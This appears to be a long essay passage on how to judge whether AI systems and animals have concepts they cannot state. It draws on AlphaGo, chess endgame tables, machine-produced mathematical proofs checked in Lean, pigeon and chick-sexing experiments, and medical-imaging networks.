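AlphaGo's collapse also limits what its successes can show. Its search spent little time on moves that the policy network rated unlikely, which may explain why it did not anticipate move 78. But after the move was played, AlphaGo could search its consequences and still misjudged them for eight moves. Whatever its value network had learned about safe positions did not carry over to this one. Human champions also miss brilliant replies, and nobody concludes that they have no concept of safety. A single failure is about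 as ambiguous as a single success, though later and much stronger Go programs have lost to weak opponents in more systematic ways.

### Perfect play from a table

Chess endgame tables also produce winning moves that nobody understands, and in their case there is no mystery about how. A table covers one set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, and gives the correct result for every position those pieces can form. A program builds it backwards from checkmate:

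1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark each position where the side to move is in checkmate as "lost in 0".
3. Mark a position as "won in 1" if the side to move can reach a position lost in 0.
4. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with larger numbers until a complete pass adds no new marks. All remaining positions are draws.

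The numbers count single moves by either side. A won position gets 1 plus the smallest number among the lost positions it can reach, because the winner wants to finish quickly. A lost position gets 1 plus the largest number among the positions it can reach, because the loser wants to hold out. Captures lead into tables with fewer pieces, so programmers build those tables first.

For example, suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on c8, Black has a king on a8, and it is Black's move. This is checkmate, so the position is lost in 0. If the rook is on c1 instead and it is White's move, the rook can go to c8, so the position is won in 1. If the rook is on c1, Black's king is on b8 and it is Black's move, the king can only go to a8. That leads to the position won in 1, so this position is lost in 2.

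A program that plays from a table looks up the positions it can reach and picks the one with the best number. It never makes a mistake, and it uses no plan or grouping of positions. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found that a king, rook and knight may need 243 moves to force a decisive capture against a king and two knights. For most of those moves the pieces seem to move aimlessly. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

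If the container port had such a table, its planners would see what they see with their present system. Each placement would turn out well, and no rule they could think of would predict the next one. A system that only stores answers can therefore produce perfect results that experts cannot explain.

### Can people learn from a table?

Experts have tried to learn more from these tables than which move to play next. In the late 1970s the American champion Walter Browne played the side with the queen in king and queen against king and rook, an ending that textbooks treated as a routine win. He played against a table built by Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs. On his first attempt, Browne couldn't win within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move.

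Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, took up the question with John Roycroft, a specialist in composed chess endings. They used the ending with a king and two bishops against a king and knight. Since 1851 players had believed that the knight's side could draw by reaching a fortress near the corner. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops can break the fortress, though winning the knight may take up to 66 moves. The planners would call the players' concept of this fortress a proxy, because it was wrong even though it had held up in every game played.

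Roycroft studied the table's play and then tried to win hard positions against it. He was as well qualified as anyone and had perfect answers to learn from, but he did not learn to win them reliably. The table may contain no pattern simple enough for a person to use, or it may contain one that Roycroft did not find in the time he had.

Computer scientist Ross Quinlan also tried to turn tables into rules. His program ID3 produces a decision tree, a sequence of questions that leads to a verdict. He applied it to king and rook against king and knight, using questions about the board that he had devised himself. The resulting trees were correct and far smaller than the table, but chess experts could make little sense of them. Because a person had written all the questions, the difficulty lay entirely in how they were combined. This shows that familiar concepts can seem alien in an unfamiliar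 combination. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, later got readable trees by having an expert first divide the problem into smaller ones with names.

Michie concluded that accuracy was too low a standard for machine learning. In 1988 he proposed a scale on which a program meets the highest standard, ultra-strong learning, only if it can teach people what it has found so that they perform better. This standard tests for useful knowledge, so a system could fail it while having a concept it cannot convey.

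### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block described a conversational version of the endgame table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He used it to argue against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything a judge types. In his example, a huge team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour ends.

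The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems can behave identically when only one of them is intelligent.

The argument applies equally to the view that a concept is an ability, because a lookup machine could have the ability. Anyone who denies that the machine has the concept must appeal to how it produces its answers, and then behaviour can only be evidence for the concept.

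One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge has 1,000 sensible things to type at each of thirty turns, the machine needs replies to 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that even an impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence. That seems right, but evaluators want to explain the behaviour of an actual system, and a mechanism that cannot exist cannot explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber built on this in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), arguing that a sufficiently long conversation can rule out a lookup machine for all practical purposes, because physical limits restrict how much information a machine can store.

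### What fits inside a network

The same reply works for Go. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp calculated that a full-sized board has about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy network with roughly 3.9 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, the network can hold at most about 1.2 × 10⁸ bits, or one bit for around every 10¹⁶² legal positions, so it cannot be a table of answers to all of them.

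This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because AlphaGo needed answers only for the positions it met. A network can also memorise a lot without storing everything. Silver and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a value network on complete games between strong human players. Positions from the same game are similar and have the same winner, and the network learned to recognise the games. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Recording the winners of 160,000 games takes only 160,000 bits, which the network could easily store. The researchers then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo had played against itself, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

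Comparing errors on old and new positions gives better evidence than counting positions, and together they make a strong case against the idea that the network has stored its answers. A network that does nearly as well on new positions as on old ones must have found some regularity they share. People often call this compression, because the network replaces a vast number of separate answers with something much smaller.

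But the small thing need not be a concept. The program that builds the endgame table is a few pages long and contains only the rules of chess and the five steps above, yet it can regenerate every entry. It compresses the table far more than any network does, and it groups positions only by how far they are from mate. A chess program that relies on search is compact for the same reason. A proxy is compact too, because the rule that containers with certain serial numbers go near the gate takes very little space to store. Even without search or proxies, a network might play well by combining thousands of small local patterns, with no single grouping that an evaluator could identify as the concept.

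### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose an evaluator sees a program make a brilliant move that no expert can explain, and considers three hypotheses. This example leaves out proxies to keep the arithmetic short, and all its numbers are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the move | Chance of such a move if true | Probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated concept | 20% | 50% | 24.9% |
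| Search with familiar concepts | 60% | 50% | 74.6% |
| Stored answers | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two numbers before it, divided by the sum of those products for all three rows. For the unstated concept, the product is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 and the sum is 0.100 + 0.300 + 0.002 = 0.402, so the value is 0.100 / 0.402, or 24.9 per cent.

The move almost rules out stored answers as an explanation, but search remains three times as probable as an unstated concept, just as it was before the move. The concept's probability rises by five percentage points only because it takes up part of what stored answers lost. Ten more brilliant moves would not change the ratio if search predicts each of them as well as the concept does. This is easy to overlook because move 37 is so dramatic that people naturally ask how likely it would be if the system had a deep new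 concept, and forget to ask how likely it would be otherwise.

Now suppose the evaluator turns the search off and the network still ranks the move first. Say the chance of this is 60 per cent if the success came from an unstated concept, 60 per cent if it came from stored answers and 10 per cent if it came from search. The probability of an unstated concept then rises to 66 per cent. But if training has built the results of earlier searches into the network, the 10 per cent figure might be 40 per cent, and the probability of an unstated concept would be only 33 per cent. So the conclusion depends heavily on this figure, which evaluators would have to justify by studying how the system learned.

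### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics makes it much easier to rule out some of the rival explanations. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent.

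Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program, the kernel, checks every step of a Lean proof against basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. About a third have formal proofs according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and 42 per cent according to Leech and colleagues. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

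Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the model can't simply have looked them up, although it may have remembered many of the ingredients. Proxies are also less of a worry, because a checked proof of a general theorem covers every case, including those nobody has thought to test. This holds only if the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, which no one had confirmed for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote. In a separate case, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

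Mathematicians' comments on the results mostly point to the two remaining explanations, search and new combinations of familiar concepts. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whom Marcus quotes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, attributed this to superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it and tried to prove it, while the model kept pursuing approaches that a person might have dismissed.

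The most celebrated result of October concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The model's 199-page paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8, a result mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Earlier mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof was full of things people had toyed with but had never put together (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). The work drew on earlier techniques by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026).

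In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick and two papers that rely on it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thinks could hardly be further apart. This is fairly good evidence that the model has a concept, in the sense of something it can reuse in new cases. But Sauer could state the concept, because he had been using it for years.

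The 372 successes are also a selection from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI has not published which ones it failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. With the full list, rather than just a count of successes, mathematicians could check whether the successes cluster in a way that no known technique explains, which would be a reason to suspect a new concept.

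### Looking for a new definition

Mathematicians usually introduce new concepts as definitions. Defining negative numbers, for instance, gave an answer to "two minus three", which had been considered a mistake. An unfamiliar definition in a machine-written proof would be a strong candidate for a concept that humans had lacked if it made other proofs shorter.

The lines a definition saves can be roughly estimated. If a 50-line definition shortens an argument from 400 lines to 100 in each of twelve places, it saves 12 × 300 − 50 = 3,550 lines. A definition that appears only once gives little reason to call it reusable, however strange it looks. A saving alone doesn't show that a definition captures a new concept, since some definitions are mere bookkeeping and others are old ideas under new names. But anyone with the Lean code can count how often a definition appears, which the port's planners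 can't do for whatever guides their system.

So far the October papers have produced no agreed example. The quasi-Riemann paper contains a new sieve, a method of counting primes by filtering out other numbers. Leech and colleagues say that four other papers in the release cite the result, though those papers may need only the theorem and not the method. The quasi-Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Another of the October papers claims that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The problem had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain simple kind of formula. If the model's proof is correct, it solves this famous problem without the definition that seemed to be missing. The proof depends on two other new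 results that are also unconfirmed.

A better candidate appeared on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. By the next day the organisations behind Lean had checked the code. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, they confirmed that it states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. Yates thinks this may be mathematics' Move 37 moment.

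*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces Alpöge's description of the central idea. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which uses multiplicity, the number of times a zero repeats. Mathematicians usually detect a repeated zero by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, an established technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

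The method also proves a more general version of the hypothesis, so it works to some extent beyond the original problem. Yet its parts have names, and Alpöge could say in a few lines what they do together. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The second is close to a new combination of familiar concepts. Keating's first impression is that the proof has completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann one, while James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of it is conceptual and how much uses existing techniques. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* likewise describes the proof as too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

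The proof's length may soon matter less. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, so most of the code was unnecessary. Any definitions that remain after further cuts would be the ones to study.

### Stated but not understood

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify Alpöge's proof, calls the situation ridiculous because mathematicians know that the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. Even so, somebody can point to the line that states any new concept among the proof's definitions, because every definition in a Lean proof is written in terms of earlier ones, down to the axioms.

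If planners have only the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the port system's red light flash, they can sort new containers only while the light works. With a definition in Lean, they could keep sorting after switching off the system that wrote it. Even before anyone understood what the definition was for, they could apply it to new cases, change one condition and see which theorems fail, or prove that it is equivalent to something in a textbook. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by HeadTopics in an excerpt from WIRED Japan, distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it. He expects that mathematicians working together could reduce this proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages.

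Humans have also written proofs that no individual grasps. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages by many mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it when the company Axiom Math announced a formal version in November. The mathematicians had defined all its concepts, but nobody had a view of the whole.

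A finished proof gives the steps but not the reasons for trying them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis includes the chain length √*X*, but not what led Claude to suggest it. Perhaps Claude tried many lengths, or perhaps it has learned to recognise when an idea from one area will work in another, which would be a reusable way of assessing cases that nobody has put into words. The Lean code would be the same either way. Records of abandoned attempts would help distinguish these explanations, since a system that can tell which routes are promising should give up on the bad ones early. For the October results, OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems.

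## Sorting experiments with animals, human experts and medical-image networks

Psychologists cannot ask animals to prove that they have a concept, so they test how animals sort things. For example, they reward a pigeon for sorting a chosen set of pictures in a certain way, then see how it sorts new ones. Researchers have run much the same experiment on people and neural networks, and the results raise the same problems of interpretation.

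### Pigeons and photographs

The Harvard psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported the classic experiment in *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon* (1964). They showed five pigeons colour slides, about 80 per session, from a collection of more than 1,200. Around half the slides contained at least one person, who might be close or distant, alone or in a group, or partly hidden. Pecking a key could produce food only while a slide with a person was showing. The pigeons soon pecked faster at slides with people than at slides without, even when the slides were new to them.

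Twelve years later, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, reported similar results for other categories. Eleven pigeons each learned to pick out trees, water or one particular woman. After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten more with only new pictures. Each session had 40 pictures from the category and 40 from outside it, which the researchers ranked by how fast the bird pecked. If every picture from the category is paired with every picture from outside it, their score is the proportion of pairs in which the bird pecked faster at the picture from the category. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The average score was 0.853 for trees, or about 1,365 of the 1,600 pairs in a session, and 0.79 for both water and the woman. Medical researchers use the same measure for networks that read images, and call it the area under the curve, or AUC.

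The pigeons did about as well on new pictures as on a mixture of old and new ones, so they probably weren't relying on memorized answers. They also correctly sorted lookalikes such as celery and a vine on a cement wall. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that the birds classified pictures by principles about as complex as ours, but the researchers couldn't say what those principles were.

Later work suggests that the principles may have been simpler. In *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, Lea and Wills (2008) describe a study in which pigeons told male from female faces largely by texture. In other experiments, researchers made artificial pictures that differed in five features, each of which predicted the reward equally well. The birds usually relied on some features and neglected others, although they could learn any of the five on its own. So a pigeon might sort pictures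 of trees or people well using only a few cues, and nobody has a complete list of what tends to appear with people in photographs.

### Pigeons and breast cancer

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, trained pigeons to tell malignant from benign breast tissue in microscope images, a task that people need training for. They split the 48 images at each of three magnifications into two sets of 24. Each bird trained on one set by looking at an image and then pecking a blue or a yellow button, and it received food only for the right answer. Accuracy rose from 50 to 85 per cent in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in images from the other set and gave food whichever button the bird pecked for these, so the birds could not learn the answers during the test.

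Other birds learned to find specks of calcium in mammograms, which can be a sign of cancer, or to tell benign from malignant masses, which is hard even for radiologists. On the first day of testing, the average scores were:

| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue under the microscope | 87% | 85% |
| Calcium specks in mammograms | 83% | 69% |
| Masses in mammograms | 71% | 50% |

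The birds that sorted masses trained for 80 days. The best two reached about 80 per cent accuracy on their training images, but all the birds performed at chance on new images because they had memorised the training ones. An evaluator who saw only the training scores would have credited the best two with nearly the same skill as the birds that sorted tissue.

Malignant tissue samples also tended to be darker and have more contrast, so the birds could have been relying on brightness. To test this, Levenson and colleagues trained four more birds on images with a single purple hue and roughly equal brightness. These birds learned the training images, but they did worse on new images than the first group, though still well above chance. Brightness and colour had therefore helped the first group, but birds could do part of the task using only the shape or texture of the tissue.

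Levenson and colleagues also pooled the votes of the four birds and described the group's accuracy as 99 per cent. That figure is an AUC of 0.99, not a percentage of correct answers. The birds had already trained on the images used, so the figure doesn't measure how the group would do on new ones.

### Recognising a dead ant

The tissue-sorting birds come close to having a concept, if a concept is a way of grouping cases that carries over to new ones. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, Allen and Hauser (1991) set a higher standard. They distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. Workers of one ant species carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. They do the same with almost anything that smells of oleic acid, a product of decay, including live ants that an experimenter has daubed with it. In an ordinary nest only dead ants have the smell, so the workers can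 recognise dead ants, but they don't recognise them as dead. Similarly, a person could learn to pick out distributors from a pile of engine parts by their shape, without knowing what a distributor does.

Allen and Hauser propose two tests for whether an animal has a concept. The animal should be able to use information from different senses and cues in a range of situations, and it should be able to change what it treats as evidence when that evidence proves misleading. For the second test, they imagine an experimenter who drugs an animal so that it seems dead, lets its companions see it wake up, and later drugs the same animal again and then a different one. If the companions no longer react to either animal as they would to a death, they are distinguishing death from its usual signs. Allen and Hauser present this as a thought experiment to concentrate on problems of method, and they note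 that carrying it out would raise practical and ethical difficulties. They say such tests can make it plausible that an animal has some concept, but cannot settle exactly which one.

Pigeons in a sorting experiment have no opportunity to pass either test, since they can only respond by pecking. The same is true of a network that labels images. Its weights are fixed once training ends, so mistakes it makes in use cannot change what it treats as evidence. If engineers retrain it to correct a mistake, it is the engineers who have noticed the mistake, not the network.

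Davidson would not have accepted even a perfect result on both tests. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. We say the dog believes that the cat went up that oak. But the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, or the tree the cat climbed last time, and nothing in the dog's behaviour seems to show which of these descriptions it has in mind. Davidson also argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that a belief may be false. Someone who expects a coin in their pocket and finds none is surprised to realise they were wrong. He thought that a creature gets the idea of being wrong only by using language to communicate with others about things they all respond to.

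In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen later proposed criteria that come closer to Davidson's demand without requiring language. He suggested that we have good reason to attribute a concept to an animal if it sorts systematically, detects some of its own sorting errors and learns to sort better as a result. A follower of Davidson could object that correcting an error doesn't require thinking of it as an error, since a thermostat corrects the temperature. Unlike an animal that meets Allen's criteria, though, a thermostat doesn't learn to detect temperature better.

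It's also unclear how well tests designed for animals transfer to AI. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"? (2026)*, the abstract of a talk, recommends borrowing methods developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. But it suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, a model may pass a test without having the other abilities that usually accompany passing it in children. The abstract has not been peer reviewed.

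### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to read and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was not cheating. Hans also answered strangers' questions, and a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no tricks.

Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questions that the questioner could not answer. When Hans had to read numbers from cards, his accuracy was 98 per cent if the questioner had seen the number and 8 per cent otherwise. Hans also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst eventually worked out that questioners leaned forward to watch the hoof and, without realising it, straightened up very slightly when the count reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move.

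Before Pfungst's work, nobody could have described the real cue Hans was responding to, so someone who said in 1904 that the horse used a cue his examiners couldn't state would have been right. The mistake was to think the cue had to do with numbers. More sums of the same kind would not have exposed that mistake, because the questioner always knew the answer.

In medical data, the hospital an image came from can give away the answer, as a questioner can. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found that a network could identify which of two hospital systems had taken an X-ray more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images, so a network could detect it quite well just by recognising the hospital system.

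### Chick sexers

Some people also sort very well without being able to say how. Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, long before the difference becomes obvious. A professional chick sexer opens the chick's vent, looks at it for about half a second, and sorts around 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes a sexer who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Philosophers have used chick sexers as an example of people who know something without being able to justify it.

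Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 pictures of chicks' vents and asked him to circle the part that mattered. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead in each picture. The researchers noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they drew this difference for Carlson, he agreed that it was how to tell the sexes apart.

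They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet with sketches, which took about a minute to read. People with no experience got 60.5 per cent of the pictures right before reading it and 84 per cent afterwards. A group that took the test twice without the sheet went from 59 to 54 per cent, so practice does not explain the improvement. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures, which came from a study of rare and difficult types.

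The pattern of errors is better evidence than the scores are that the sheet had captured what the professionals do. The correlation between beginners and professionals in how often they got each picture right rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. If the beginners had learned a different rule that also worked, they would probably not have started failing on the same pictures as the professionals.

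The instruction alone did not make anyone a chick sexer, because the job also requires handling live birds, and professionals spend years learning rare types for which the simple rule doesn't work. Biederman and Shiffrar think the professionals match these to remembered examples. So the full skill seems to combine one simple contrast with a store of special cases, both of which are among the rival explanations. Some sexers had already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but beginners didn't know where to look.

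Horsey argues that experts who seem to recognise something as a whole are usually combining separate cues without being aware of it. Bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its "jizz", the overall impression it gives. In one story he tells, a crowd gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The tail must have contributed to the overall impression, although the watchers would not have listed it as the cue they used.

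### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists look at fundus photographs every day, but they could not tell a man's from a woman's and had not known that the images contained this information. A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on data from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people, and reported an AUC of 0.97 for sex. This result on new patients makes it unlikely that the networks had memorised the answers. Because the two groups came from different sources, it is also less likely that the networks relied on a quirk of one clinic's data.

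Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps of the parts of each photograph that influenced the prediction, which highlighted areas such as the optic disc and the blood vessels. A heat map shows where a cue is but not what it is, like Carlson's circles without the explanation that males are convex.

In *Predicting sex from fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Edward Korot and colleagues tested another network on patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It identified the patient's sex correctly about 85 per cent of the time if the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, was healthy, and about 69 per cent of the time if it was diseased. So the network probably relied on something in or near the fovea, though disease can also change other parts of the eye.

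Parsa Delavari and colleagues went further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained a network to tell male from female retinas, studied its heat maps and wrote down 14 guesses about how the two might differ. They tested the guesses on a new set of images, which left nine, and then on another set, which left five. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches, had more nodes and covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. They then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or a group of non-experts, and afterwards they did much better.

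So people can now partly state something that was unstated in 2018. But the experiment does not show that the network uses the five features, since its heat maps only suggested where to look. A comparison of errors like Biederman and Shiffrar's would help test this. If the trained ophthalmologists and the network tend to misclassify the same eyes, they are probably using much the same features. Some of the five features may also be side effects of something else, such as men having slightly larger eyes on average.

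### Recorded race from X-rays

The search for a cue has been less successful with X-rays. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, including those from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists cannot predict race from these images, and nobody knew of anything in them that would make it possible.

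The researchers tested several possible proxies. Predicting race from body mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from patients' diseases gave 0.61. Average bone density differs between racial groups, so they removed the brightest parts of the images, where bone density would show, and the AUC stayed at around 0.95. Covering particular regions of the body didn't remove the ability to predict race either.

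They also degraded the images with two kinds of filter. A low-pass filter blurs an image and leaves only broad areas of light and dark, while a high-pass filter removes those and leaves only fine edges and texture. The networks could still predict race after a good deal of either kind of filtering, even from some high-pass images that no longer looked like X-rays to a person. So the information is not confined to one place, as it is with the bump on a chick, or to one level of detail. It could come from many small differences in anatomy, or from a difference in how staff took or processed the images, which would affect every part of an image at once.

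Later studies support the second possibility to some extent. Grant Duffy and colleagues, in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. They varied the AUC for race from 0.53 to 0.85 by changing how strongly age or sex correlated with race in the training data. The AUC for sex hardly changed when they altered the mix of races. This suggests that the networks could detect sex fairly directly, but that much of their accuracy in predicting race came from other characteristics.

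In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (2024), William Lotter found that AI predictions of race changed with technical settings, such as how much of the body an X-ray shows and the range of brightness it displays. In the hospital data, these settings also differed between racial groups. Lotter does not claim that they explain the whole effect, and there is still no full explanation.

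Networks can also pick up this kind of information without being trained to. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied models that had learned to diagnose disease from X-rays paired with written reports. The models' activations contained a lot of information about patients' age, sex and race. The same year, Chi-Yu Chen and colleagues, in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, reported an AUC of about 0.67 for predicting a patient's type of insurance. The signal remained after they controlled for age, race and sex, and it was spread over much of the chest. Insurance type is not an anatomical feature, so the network must be using effects of patients' wealth or of how hospitals treat people with different insurance.

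### Learning from what people cannot see

If a network can use information that people don't notice, researchers might be able to remove everything people do notice and see what the network learns from the rest. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues came close to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For instance, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the network labels it a frog. Many researchers had assumed that such mistakes were meaningless glitches.

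Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function *f* that gives each image *x* a number. For two categories, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive, because its sign then tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust. The experiment tests whether a network can learn from such features alone:

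1. Train an ordinary network on photographs with correct labels.
2. Take each training photograph and alter its pixels slightly until the network gives it a chosen wrong label. In the strictest version, every kind of object gets one fixed wrong label, so that, say, every dog becomes a "frog".
3. Save the altered photographs with the wrong labels.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs only.
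5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. A network that learned from the visible content would call dogs frogs in the final test and score close to zero. On a standard collection with ten kinds of object, where guessing scores 10 per cent, the new network got 43.7 per cent right. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, it got 63.3 per cent. A network trained on the original photographs with correct labels got 95.3 per cent. So the small alterations contained information about real frogs that the new network could use.

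Other researchers questioned how much this proves. In *Adversarial Examples are Just "Bugs", Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran made alterations that fooled one network, but a second network learned nothing from them, so at least some adversarial examples are glitches. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn a surprising amount from unaltered photographs with wrong labels, provided the labels are another network's genuine mistakes. If a network mistakes a dog for a frog, the dog probably looks a bit like a frog, so the mistake passes on some of what the first network learned. The network in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues may therefore have been partly copying the first one.

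The features may also not be reusable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that these fragile features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images, and that robust features carried over better. By the working definition of a concept, this counts against calling the fragile features concepts.

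"Invisible" may also be slightly too strong. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two almost identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People were more likely than chance to choose the version that had been altered to make a network classify it as a cat, even though neither version looked anything like one.

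### Artefacts or real patterns

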